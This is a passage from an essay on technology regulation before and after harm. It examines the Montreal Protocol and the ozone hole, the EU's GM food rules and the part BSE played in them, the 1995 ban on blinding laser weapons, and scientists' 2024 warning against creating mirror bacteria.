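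The models of the time could not have predicted the hole because they mainly covered reactions between gases, like the four steps above, which should have thinned the ozone slowly and mostly at great height. Over Antarctica, a ring of winter winds called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Chlorine compounds that are normally harmless to ozone react on the cloud particles to form compounds that destroy it when sunlight returns in spring. Benedick reports that chlorine had roughly tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect. Once it passed about two parts per billion, the spring ozone collapsed.

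The ozone hole is a clear case of undetected harm if damage to the ozone layer counts as harm. Injury to people is much harder to establish. Benedick notes that during the negotiations there was no evidence that ultraviolet-B had increased at ground level, and that the few available measurements showed a decrease. Skin cancers take years to develop, and one caused by a thinner ozone layer looks the same as any other, so no doctor in 1987 could have attributed a patient's cancer to CFCs.

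### The Montreal Protocol of September 1987

Formal talks on cutting CFCs began in December 1986. That month the EPA's magazine, the EPA Journal (1986), carried an article by Rowland on the threat to the ozone layer and another by a doctor on skin cancer as a consequence of losing it. By then the public knew about the Antarctic ozone hole, but scientists disagreed about its cause. Serious researchers considered chlorine, the cycle of solar activity, and a change in air currents that might be bringing up air with little ozone. An American expedition went to Antarctica between August and November 1986 to investigate the cause. Its report said only that man-made chemicals "probably" played an important role.

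Two members of the American delegation disagree about how much the ozone hole affected the negotiations. Benedick states that during the talks most scientists regarded it as an anomaly, because it did not match the models and might have had natural causes. In his view the treaty was "preventive action on a global scale" and not a response to harmful events. Robert Reinstein, the alternate chief negotiator at Montreal, calls the discovery "one of the big events affecting the negotiations" in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. He mentions the worries of the Nordic countries and New Zealand, which lie far from the equator and have many light-skinned people.

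Neither witness is ideal. Benedick was testifying to the Senate in 2005, when he wanted it to use the ozone treaty as a model for acting on climate change under uncertainty, and a purely preventive treaty suited that argument better. Reinstein was recalling events long afterwards. He gives 1992 as the target date for the treaty's 50 per cent cut in CFCs, whereas the EPA gives 1998. He also refers to ozone losses near the North Pole, which scientists confirmed only after the treaty.

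Evidence from the time mostly supports Benedick on the arguments negotiators used. According to an account published by the National Academies, scientists advised the policy group on what would happen if CFC releases kept growing by several per cent a year, grew at half that rate, or stayed level. The forecasts were for average ozone worldwide, which leaves out the special conditions of the Antarctic spring. The same account gives renewed growth in CFC production as one of the main reasons interest in controls had revived. According to Benedick, the models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing levels of emissions.

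The treaty's terms also suggest that it was not designed to close the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments agreed to cut production and consumption of five CFCs to half their 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze three halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, at 1986 levels from 1992. CFCs last so long that even at half the old rate of production, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising, and scientists later worked out that holding it steady would make the Antarctic loss permanent. Negotiators who believed that CFCs were causing the hole and wanted to close it would have needed to stop production almost completely.

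But a delegation can benefit from a fact that it leaves out of its arguments. The ozone hole had put ozone in the newspapers and shown that the atmosphere could behave in ways nobody had predicted. This gave even people who were unsure of the hole's cause a reason to distrust the reassuring models. Reinstein is therefore probably right about the mood and Benedick about the official case. In 1987, opponents inside the Reagan administration tried to weaken the American position, arguing among other things that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress and the press ridiculed them, and the president decided in favour of strong controls. The hole probably contributed to that reaction, though neither account proves it.

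#### Where the treaty's rules came from

Much of the treaty's text came from trade negotiation. Reinstein had worked on chemical trade for the White House, and he joined the talks because a colleague had warned him that the environmental officials were "way into trade". The hardest dispute was over what to limit. The Americans wanted to control each country's consumption, which the negotiators calculated without measuring any actual use:

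consumption = production + imports − exports

The European Community wanted the treaty to limit only production. Reinstein explains that Europe exported about 40 per cent of its output. Under a production-only limit, European companies could have supplied their home customers by exporting less, and countries that relied on those exports would have borne the shortage.

He worked out a compromise over dinner with a Community official whom he knew from negotiations about steel. The treaty would control both quantities, with some flexibility for companies that wanted to close one plant and run another at full capacity. Because both men had instructions to hold firm, they asked a Swedish delegate to propose the compromise. The restrictions on trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty followed the exceptions in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty of the period.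 Unlike the standards that the genetic engineers took from germ laboratories, these borrowed institutions had not arisen from injuries.

The Montreal Protocol came after the ozone layer had begun to thin and after scientists had discovered the ozone hole, but before they had proved what caused it. It was anticipatory for skin cancer and for most of the ozone loss that CFCs would have caused. Morris summarises studies predicting that, without the treaty, ozone depletion would have become severe across the globe by the middle of this century.

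Some agreement on controls would probably have come without the discovery of the ozone hole. Production was growing, the Vienna Convention provided a framework, and an alliance of about 500 American companies accepted international limits in September 1986, before the talks opened. But the alliance's decision came more than a year after Farman's paper, so the discovery may have influenced it. It is less clear that Europe would have accepted a 50 per cent cut.

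### From Montreal to London

While delegates were settling the final text in Montreal, a scientific expedition was flying instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere. Its first results, released about two weeks after the signing, showed high levels of chlorine and the deepest ozone loss so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a large international review of the evidence, reported that CFCs and halons were responsible for the hole. It also found that ozone had declined by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986 over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. The forecasts behind the Montreal Protocol had not allowed for the hole or for these declines.

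In London in 1990, governments replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000 and added more chemicals, including the common solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane. The negotiators had planned for such changes by creating expert panels to review the evidence regularly. The number of controlled substances has grown from eight to more than ninety.

The London decision was a reaction to direct harm, since it followed proof that the regulated chemicals had damaged the ozone layer. Scientists also based the new goal on that damage, calculating that chlorine would have to fall from three parts per billion to two for the hole to close. Two parts per billion was the level of the early 1970s, just before the Antarctic losses began. Without the 1988 findings, governments might still have tightened the treaty as substitutes for CFCs became cheaper, but they would have had no obvious reason to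 choose a complete phase-out so soon. Benedick writes that the phase-out came faster than any of the Montreal negotiators had dreamed possible.

Ozone is recovering slowly. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, note that researchers have reported signs of healing since emissions fell. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full report of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

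In November 2026, US government atmospheric scientists still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century, although that year's hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex and cites an estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak. The same month, the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaties, also judged the recovery to be on track.

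Part of the remaining risk comes from CFCs and related substances that factories use as raw materials, or feedstocks, for other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstock leaks, together with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. The treaty's members postponed a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

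## European rules on genetically modified food after mad cow disease

Many accounts say that Europe regulates genetically modified (GM) crops far more strictly than the United States does because of Britain's mad cow scandal. The skin cancers that American officials cited against CFCs were at least the same kind of harm as the one they feared, but mad cow disease was a different kind of harm from any feared from GM food. It spread because farmers fed cattle the remains of other animals, whereas breeders make GM crops by adding or altering genes.

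Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), destroys the brains of cattle. Vets in Britain recognised it in the mid-1980s. The agent is a prion, a misfolded protein that contains no DNA. For years British officials insisted that beef was safe. Ansell and Vogel (2006), in *The Contested Governance of European Food Safety*, recall that the agriculture minister, John Gummer, publicly fed his four-year-old daughter a hamburger to prove it. In March 1996 the government reversed its position and announced that ten people had developed a form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, and that BSE was the likely cause. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union (EU) law, then banned all exports of British beef. When Ansell and Vogel wrote, 137 British people had died, and the toll kept rising slowly for some years.

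### Rules before and after the scandal

Ministers from the member states adopted the first European rules on GM crops in 1990, six years before that announcement. These were set out in Directive 90/220, on the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms. Officials had started work on such rules in the mid-1980s, according to Lynch and Vogel's *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* (about 2001). The Commission's environment department drafted the directive, despite strong objections from the research department.

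The directive set conditions for releasing recombinant organisms, which the NIH guidelines of 1976 had put off. Anyone planning a field trial had to send an environmental risk assessment to the national authority. Selling a GM product required a further approval, to which any member state could object. Article 16 allowed a government to provisionally restrict or ban an approved product if it had good reason to think the product endangered health or the environment. These rules applied to a crop because of how breeders had made it. American officials had instead decided that only the features of the final plant should matter and that existing laws were enough.

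Public interest grew sharply at the end of 1996, when the first shipments of American GM soybeans and maize arrived. The sellers had not separated the GM soybeans from ordinary ones, and Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes because nobody could guarantee that it contained no GM beans. The EU responded by requiring labels. A regulation that took effect in May 1997 covered new foods that differed from existing ones, and another measure that September extended the requirement to the soybeans and maize already approved. In January 2000 the EU set the threshold for labelling at 1 per cent GM material.

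The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Governments kept this moratorium going by withholding their consent, without passing a law to impose it.

The EU then rewrote its legislation. Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 directive, limited each approval to ten years and required companies to monitor their products after sale. The General Food Law of 2002 required businesses to record where all their food came from, and created the European Food Safety Authority. In 2003 two regulations made that authority responsible for assessing GM food and animal feed, and required labels even on refined products such as oil in which no altered DNA remained. Accidental traces of up to 0.9 per cent were exempt from labelling.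 The Commission approved a GM sweet corn in 2004, which ended the moratorium.

The General Food Law has the clearest origin of these measures. It was a reaction to direct harm, since it covers all food and food had already killed people. Lynch and Vogel trace the plan for a food authority to the BSE failure, when the Commission had relied on a veterinary committee with a British chairman. The committee's advice mostly reflected the thinking of the British agriculture ministry. GM crops later came under the new authority, which governments had designed in response to BSE rather than to any harm from the crops.

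### How far opinion surveys support the link

Lynch and Vogel write that it is "impossible to exaggerate" how much the handling of BSE affected European attitudes to GM food. Their reasons are that GM soybeans reached Europe in the same year that ministers admitted BSE could kill people, and that in both cases experts had vouched for a new way of producing food that seemed to benefit farmers and companies more than consumers. In Britain the share of people strongly opposed to GM food rose from 29 to 40 per cent between 1996 and 1998.

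Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, reported a similar change across the EU. His group surveyed 16,082 people in 1999 and asked whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Most of the consistent answers fell into three patterns. Supporters saw benefits and no risk, risk-tolerant supporters saw both, and opponents saw only risk. Among people who fitted one of these patterns on GM food, the share of opponents rose from 39 per cent in 1996 to 53 per cent in 1999.

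Many people fitted none of the patterns, so the change looks different as a share of everyone interviewed. Opponents rose only from 20 to 24 per cent, while the two kinds of supporter together fell from 32 to 21 per cent. Gaskell also found that Europeans were neutral about GM crops, hostile to GM food and favourable to medicines made with the same techniques. He suggested that BSE and other food scares "may be" the reason. These differences are better evidence of a link with BSE than the trend is, since a general dislike of genetic engineering would have affected attitudes to all three.

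The trend is a flawed test of BSE's effect. The 1996 survey took place in October and November, more than six months after the British announcement, so any sudden loss of confidence that spring was already in the starting figure. Something else may have caused the later rise. Scottish scientists revealed Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997, and within days newspapers were writing about eugenics and human cloning. Supermarkets also withdrew GM ingredients, mainly to protect their competitive position, according to Gaskell. Shoppers in his British focus groups took this as confirmation that they had been eating something unsafe for years.

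AI Impacts includes both BSE and Dolly in its list of warning signs from the history of technologies other than AI. The list counts as a warning sign any event that increases concern about a particular danger, whether or not the event is itself a catastrophe. Jeffrey Heninger, its main author, rated how relevant each event was to the problem campaigners wanted to address. He rated eight of the twelve entries "High", including the Chernobyl reactor accident and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. BSE and Dolly are the only two he rated "Low".

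Heninger lists rising opposition to GM crops, supermarket withdrawals and the moratorium as the results of both events, so his list cannot show how much of the rise in opposition was due to mad cow disease. He says he is less confident of entries that did not come from a full case study. He overstates in saying that the moratorium "persists today", since approvals resumed in 2004 and Spanish farmers had planted tens of thousands of hectares of GM crops by the middle of that decade. But the "Low" rating is sound, because prions in cattle feed do not make an altered gene in a soybean more or less dangerous.

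### What BSE does not explain

Europeans disagreed about genetic engineering before March 1996. Lynch and Vogel cite a 1995 survey in which consumers said whether they considered it a serious health hazard. The table's second column of figures gives Gaskell's percentages of opponents for 1999, among people who fitted one of his three patterns. The two surveys used different questions, so the order of the countries is more informative than the size of any change.

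| Country | Called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, 1995 | Opponents of GM food, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85% | 59% |
| Austria | 60% | 70% |
| Germany | 57% | 51% |
| Netherlands | 48% | 25% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 53% |
| France | 38% | 65% |

Almost all the human victims of BSE were British, but in both surveys the British were less hostile than the Swedes or the Austrians, and Britain was not among the five governments that declared a halt in 1999. Only 21 per cent of Americans saw a serious hazard in 1995, so the difference between Europeans and Americans was also older than the scandal.

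A longer series of surveys covers the years before and after the announcement. In *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues (2006) calculated an index of optimism about biotechnology by subtracting the percentage of pessimists from the percentage of optimists and dividing by the total who had an opinion. In Britain the index fell from 47 in 1993 to 26 in 1996, one of the steepest falls in Europe, as one would expect if BSE had frightened people there. But over the same three years it hardly moved in France or Belgium, rose in the Netherlands and stayed at 17 in Germany, where it had already dropped from 42 between 1991 and 1993. It fell further in Greece than in Britain, from 47 to 22, although the great majority of cases of the human disease were in Britain.

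The BSE explanation also fits the years after 1999 poorly. By 2005 optimism about biotechnology had returned to its 1991 level, and Gaskell and colleagues found much more trust in scientists and industry than in 1999. If distrust had been the main cause of hostility to GM food, the hostility should have faded too, but 58 per cent of people who fitted one of the three patterns were opponents in 2005. Nanowerk's *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010) reports that the next survey again found entrenched views on GM food, although the crisis of confidence of the 1990s had mostly passed. However, opinions can outlast the events that formed them, and by then GM food had been controversial for more than a decade.

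#### Farmers, trade and politics

American critics suspected Europe of protecting its farmers. The American share of European maize imports fell from 86 per cent in 1995 to 12 per cent in 1999, and Lynch and Vogel put the loss to American exporters at about $200 million a year. But they found little sign that European farmers gained. Europe grew nearly all the maize it needed and very few soybeans, and most of both crops went to feed animals, so restrictions tended to raise farmers' costs. The main French farmers' union favoured GM maize. European seed companies such as Novartis and Zeneca faced the same obstacles as Monsanto, the American firm that took most of the public blame. This is fairly strong evidence against a plan to shut out imports, though ministers may still have found it easy to give way to voters because the crops promised European consumers so little.

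Domestic politics explains some decisions better than trade or mad cow disease. France was the only country to vote for authorising the cultivation of GM maize in June 1997. That year the Green Party entered the French government, and its environment minister, Dominique Voynet, helped to reverse the policy. French ministers were also still suffering from a scandal in which officials had let haemophiliacs receive blood contaminated with the AIDS virus. Lynch and Vogel link the contaminated blood to more than 300 deaths. Courts convicted several senior medical officials, and they think the memory made French politicians very cautious about any threat to health, including GM food.

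Without BSE, Europe would still have had an approval system, since the 1990 directive already provided one. It would probably have had labels too, because the Nordic and Austrian public was already uneasy. Governments had also begun to disagree, with Denmark and Austria opposing a British application to sell GM oilseed rape before anyone had announced a human case linked to BSE. But a moratorium lasting several years needed support from larger countries, and BSE and the blood scandal probably did much to win that support. BSE contributed more to the creation of the European Food Safety Authority than to any other part of the system.

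### Borrowed distrust

Teller's reactor committee used X-ray injuries as evidence of how much radiation a body could stand. BSE gave Europeans a reason to doubt officials who said that a new food was safe, but no comparable evidence about GM crops themselves. Borrowed distrust means disbelieving the authorities about one activity because they were wrong about another. It can be reasonable even when the activities have nothing physical in common, because the same ministries and advisers may be responsible for both.

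The *PABE Final report*, from an EU-funded research project on public views of agricultural biotechnology, describes focus groups held in several countries, some of them in 1999. Participants often brought up BSE, but they also mentioned asbestos and pesticides, including DDT. They objected to the phrase "no scientific evidence of harm", which British ministers had in effect relied on over beef, because a lack of evidence might mean only that nobody had looked for long enough. They did not expect to live without risk, but wanted officials to admit what they didn't know.

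The same researchers list the belief that BSE destroyed public trust as one of ten "myths" that officials and companies held about the public. In the focus groups, people described the authorities' conduct over BSE as normal, and many seemed never to have trusted them much. Participants worried about how institutions behave and how living things behave outside a laboratory. The most dismissive officials thought the public had confused BSE with genetic modification, and pointed out that prions have no DNA, but a lesson in genetics would not have answered these worries.

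Focus groups held after 1996 are poor evidence of what people thought before it, because people who had watched ministers retreat over beef may wrongly remember having always been sceptical. The project does show that people used BSE as an example in their arguments, whether or not it first caused their distrust. Lynch and Vogel report that at the end of the 1990s, 90 per cent of Americans believed the agriculture department's statements on biotechnology, while 12 per cent of Europeans trusted their national regulators.

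### Justified caution or misplaced fear

Defenders of the rules can argue that Europeans learned the right lesson from BSE. The human illness it caused took years to appear, and early official assurances proved wrong. Monitoring after sale, labels and tracing would help reveal a slow effect that tests before approval had missed. People in the focus groups asked how anyone would notice an illness caused by GM food if nobody knew who had eaten it. Having a separate body assess risks also addresses the weakness that BSE exposed, which was that the committee was too close to one ministry.

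Critics reply that Europeans had no grounds for suspecting the crops themselves. In May 2000 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the safety of the GM foods then on sale and found nothing inherently dangerous in moving genes between species, but recommended studies of long-term consumption. Many scientists thought the greater risks were to the environment, while the European public worried mostly about health. Lynch and Vogel regard this focus on health as a direct result of BSE.

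Europe's resistance to GM food had costs. AICGS (2013), an American institute that studies relations with Germany, wrote that the 0.9 per cent tolerance had made it "prohibitively difficult" for American firms to export processed foods to the EU. The EU's research commissioner, Philippe Busquin, warned that public hostility was driving biotechnology companies away (European Sources Online, *Public hostility scaring biotech companies away, warns Busquin*). Supporters of GM crops also blamed Europe for delaying improved varieties that could feed poor countries. Most of the focus group participants approved of that aim but doubted that companies would pursue it.

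Distrust left over from mad cow disease was a good reason to demand independent checks on genetically modified crops, but a much weaker reason to stop approving crops that had passed those checks. But the moratorium was also a way to force through stricter rules, and the Commission resumed approvals once those rules were in place.

### New genomic techniques

The EU has now relaxed the principle that the method of breeding decides which rules apply. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms made by new mutagenesis methods came under the existing GM legislation. Targeted mutagenesis changes a plant's own genes at chosen points, and cisgenesis inserts genes from plants with which the plant could cross naturally. In 2023 the Commission proposed separate rules for plants made by these two methods. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national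 governments, adopted the rules as Regulation 2026/1388, according to the European Commission.

The summary in the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of these plants. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, most GM requirements no longer apply to it. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes. These still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and labels, and any member state may forbid its farmers to grow them. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

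A plant that tolerates weedkiller or produces a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change to its genes. These were the main traits of the soybeans and maize that started the dispute in the 1990s.

Sellers will have to label category 1 seed, but not food made from the plants, so shoppers will lose the information people in the focus groups had wanted. Inf'OGM (2026), a French publication critical of GM crops, objects that companies will be able to sell such products without a risk assessment and without publishing a way to detect them. The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then the plants remain under the older GM rules, and the Commission has not finished the detailed procedures for deciding which plants belong in category 1.

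## Blinding laser weapons and mirror bacteria: limits before first use

The genetically modified crops that Europe restricted were already growing on American farms. Governments acted at an earlier stage in 1995, when they banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had issued them in large numbers. Since 2024, biologists have been trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Neither danger closely resembles an older one, in the way that radiation from reactors resembled X-rays. The two cases therefore look like the best evidence that people can limit a technology without relying on harm already caused by a similar one.

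### What the 1995 protocol bans

On 13 October 1995, a conference in Vienna adopted a fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that lets governments add rules on particular weapons. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether this is their only combat purpose or one of several. The ban protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or one with glasses or contact lenses. States that join may not transfer such weapons to anyone.

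Article 2 requires armed forces using other military lasers, such as tank rangefinders, to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid permanently blinding people. Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment.

According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) by Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who attended the talks, ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four objected that this would require compliance checks and that there was no time to negotiate them, so governments can still build and store the weapons. Britain and the United States worried that soldiers who blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. The German delegation replied that the conference should worry about the victims,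 but the final text puts the duty to take precautions on states rather than on soldiers.

The exemption for optical equipment is hard to interpret. A beam that burns out an electronic night sight might accidentally blind someone nearby. Binoculars contain nothing for the beam to damage, and their lenses concentrate it on the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding someone this way could not be called incidental. Delegates also disagreed about the word "specifically", which the French took to mean "exclusively". At the ICRC's urging, the delegates spelled out the broader meaning, so a weapon with several functions is illegal if blinding is one of them.

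The protocol also leaves out lasers that only dazzle. A beam that dazzles at one distance can blind at a shorter one. When the ban took effect in July 1998, American laboratories were working on many dazzling lasers. In *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998), Stephen Goose of the campaign group Human Rights Watch said they might prove to be "blinding laser weapons in disguise".

### Weapons near sale and earlier injuries

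Two weapons were close to the market while governments prepared for the conference. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco showed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines and advertised injuring enemy eyes as one of its main uses. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that it weighed nearly 73 pounds and could injure eyes at a range of two to three kilometres. The American Laser Countermeasure System fitted on a rifle, and the US Army said it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet.

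On 31 August 1995 the army signed a contract for 50 prototypes of the rifle laser, as part of a plan to buy about 2,500. The next day William Perry, the defence secretary, announced that his department prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and that it supported negotiations on a ban. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser in October, while the conference was still sitting.

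After the vote, China's delegate said that for the first time in history governments had outlawed an inhumane weapon "before it had actually been used". Doswald-Beck made a similar claim but allowed one earlier case, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which governments renounced exploding projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The 1868 case is doubtful, since Human Rights Watch writes that governments were already using exploding bullets. The claim about lasers also needs qualifying, because lasers had injured people before 1995:

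- British warships carried a laser in the early 1980s to dazzle attacking pilots, and it reportedly disturbed the sight of some during the Falklands War.
- An American military intelligence centre thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq war. It added that troops might have used tank rangefinders or other lasers deliberately to blind.
- Two American soldiers suffered apparent laser burns to the retina during the Gulf War. One had seen a red flash from an Iraqi bunker, and the other had been on exercises among friendly forces.
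- A 19-year-old German civilian was watching an American tank on manoeuvres, about 25 metres away, when a red flash damaged both his eyes.
- One study counted 180 accidental laser injuries to eyes in the United States between 1964 and 1994, among technicians, patients, pilots and others.

Human Rights Watch collected these reports while campaigning for the ban, so it had no reason to play them down. Most concern accidents with equipment that the protocol permits, so they count as direct harm only if the regulated activity is any use of lasers, rather than the use of weapons built to blind. The main evidence of deliberate blinding is the Iran-Iraq assessment, which the intelligence centre based on inference from reports of injuries and known purchases of lasers. If troops did aim rangefinders at enemy eyes, governments acted after the harm they wanted to prevent had occurred, although the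 devices that caused it remain legal. The safer claim is that the ban came before mass production and before any confirmed blinding of an enemy with a purpose-built weapon.

### Gas, bullets and landmines

At an international Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland first proposed treating the use of lasers against people as illegal. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. One meeting covered how blindness compares with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead.

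Part of the case against blinding lasers was medical. The eye focuses a beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, which multiplies the intensity about 100,000 times, and no treatment reverses the damage. But the law of war forbids *unnecessary* suffering, so campaigners also had to show that blindness was worse than the injuries armies already inflicted. They used figures from past wars, in which about 10 per cent of casualties from conventional weapons were permanently disabled and 60 per cent recovered completely. This is borrowed harm in the strict sense, because campaigners used records of wounds from older weapons to judge how cruel a new one would be.

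In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by chemical weapons in the First World War. A 1995 Inter Press Service report described lines of blinded men walking hand in hand from the trenches. Some eye specialists compared the expected influx of patients to the burn cases that would follow a Hiroshima-sized bomb on London.

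In 1899, governments banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, names this as the other commonly cited pre-emptive weapons ban, alongside the one on blinding lasers. Armies used gas in the First World War anyway, and in the 1990s supporters of the laser ban cited its victims in arguing for the ban.

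Landmine injuries gave nobody a reason to fear lasers, but they helped the laser protocol in a more practical way. Governments called the Vienna conference because of an outcry over mines, and only persistent Swedish pressure made room on the agenda for anything new. The European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity both endorsed a laser ban in resolutions about mines. The talks on mines broke down in Vienna, while delegates settled the laser text in sessions that the chairman had limited to four half-days.

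Much of the protocol's content is also older than the weapon. The St Petersburg Declaration objected to arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", and campaigners argued that blinding lasers did this. The ICRC's question-and-answer page *Blinding laser weapons* groups them with poison, exploding bullets and fragments that X-rays cannot find. The ban's key wording came from Perry's announcement.

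The protocol's definition of permanent blindness uses a measure poorly suited to laser injuries. The loss of sight must be irreversible and seriously disabling, and vision must be worse than 20/200, meaning that the person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. The 20/200 limit came from the World Health Organization, whose definitions largely reflected its work on cataracts, which blur vision. Lasers destroy patches of the retina, and John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries, told delegates that a test of how sharply someone sees was irrelevant to such injuries. Some delegations still insisted on a number so that they could tell when someone had violated the protocol.

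#### Why the United States changed its mind

In January 1995 the United States was the only delegation openly opposed to a protocol. Its representative, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate uses of lasers outweighed any arguable humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes. Members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon, which began a review.

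During the review, Perry found few senior officers who thought blinding useful or appropriate. A gunner could not easily tell whether he had hit anyone, and a blinding laser added little on a battlefield full of guided missiles. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on the weapons without fully fielding a single system.

Without the campaign, several countries would probably have sold or issued at least some blinding lasers, though the weapons might have failed even without a treaty. The army had ordered prototypes one day before Perry's announcement, and Norinco was already advertising its product. By mid-1996, according to Doswald-Beck, there were signs that Norinco had withdrawn it.

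### A precedent for banning autonomous weapons

In 2013 a coalition of non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Ethik und Militär's *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains that the organisers modelled the campaign on those against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Mines and cluster munitions had already maimed many people when governments banned them, so only the laser protocol is a precedent for banning a weapon before it causes harm.

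Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to diplomats, draws several parallels between blinding lasers and fully autonomous weapons, including public revulsion, the danger that cheap devices would spread to terrorists and repressive governments, and doubts about whether existing law was enough. It also credits the stigma created by the ban with helping to ensure that nobody produced or used blinding lasers. That claim is hard to reconcile with the prototypes and sales leaflets that the same organisation had described twenty years earlier.

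Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, replied that blinding lasers were unusually easy to give up. She lists twelve features that make a weapon ban more likely to succeed, and finds that only one, pressure from campaign groups, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments knew what a blinding laser could do and had substitutes, including lasers that dazzle. Autonomous weapons can react faster than any person and work where no person could survive, and armies were already using some. Human Rights Watch answers that these abilities make a ban more urgent. Both points can be true, but Crootof's is more relevant to whether the laser ban is a good precedent, because states are not more willing to give up a weapon when it is more dangerous.

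### How a mirror bacterium could escape its enemies

Many molecules in living things differ from their mirror images, as a left hand differs from a right, a property called chirality. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have every chiral molecule reversed. An ordinary microbe cannot evolve into a mirror one, because evolution works in small steps and this change would have to happen all at once.

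A laboratory might eventually make mirror bacteria by combining two lines of research. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and stretches of mirror-image DNA, and other scientists are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from non-living parts. If they succeed, someone could use the same method with mirror-image parts.

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked everyone not to create mirror bacteria, which they warned might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, *Science*). The group included two Nobel laureates and some researchers who had long hoped to create such an organism. Most of the group had initially been sceptical of the danger.

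They first argue that a mirror bacterium could find enough food. It would struggle to digest many nutrients that ordinary life produces, since they have the wrong handedness. But *E. coli* and many other bacteria can grow on simple nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions could too. Many natural environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough of these nutrients to grow on, and engineers could also enable the microbe to consume ordinary glucose.

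Bacteria often enter through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. To do so, its molecules must recognise the bacteria by shape, much as a glove fits one hand. Some immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked in the body, and in many species at once, since they would not need to adapt to any one host.

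Mirror bacteria would also face fewer threats outside the body. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them, and most of the antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not work on them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that deadly infections would become widespread in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

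Several steps in the risk argument are uncertain. Nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium without making one, and the immune experiments used single proteins. Scientists know less about the defences of plants and invertebrates than about those of vertebrates. Mirror bacteria might also grow slowly on the nutrients available to them. The group therefore said that anyone who wants to create mirror life should first provide compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

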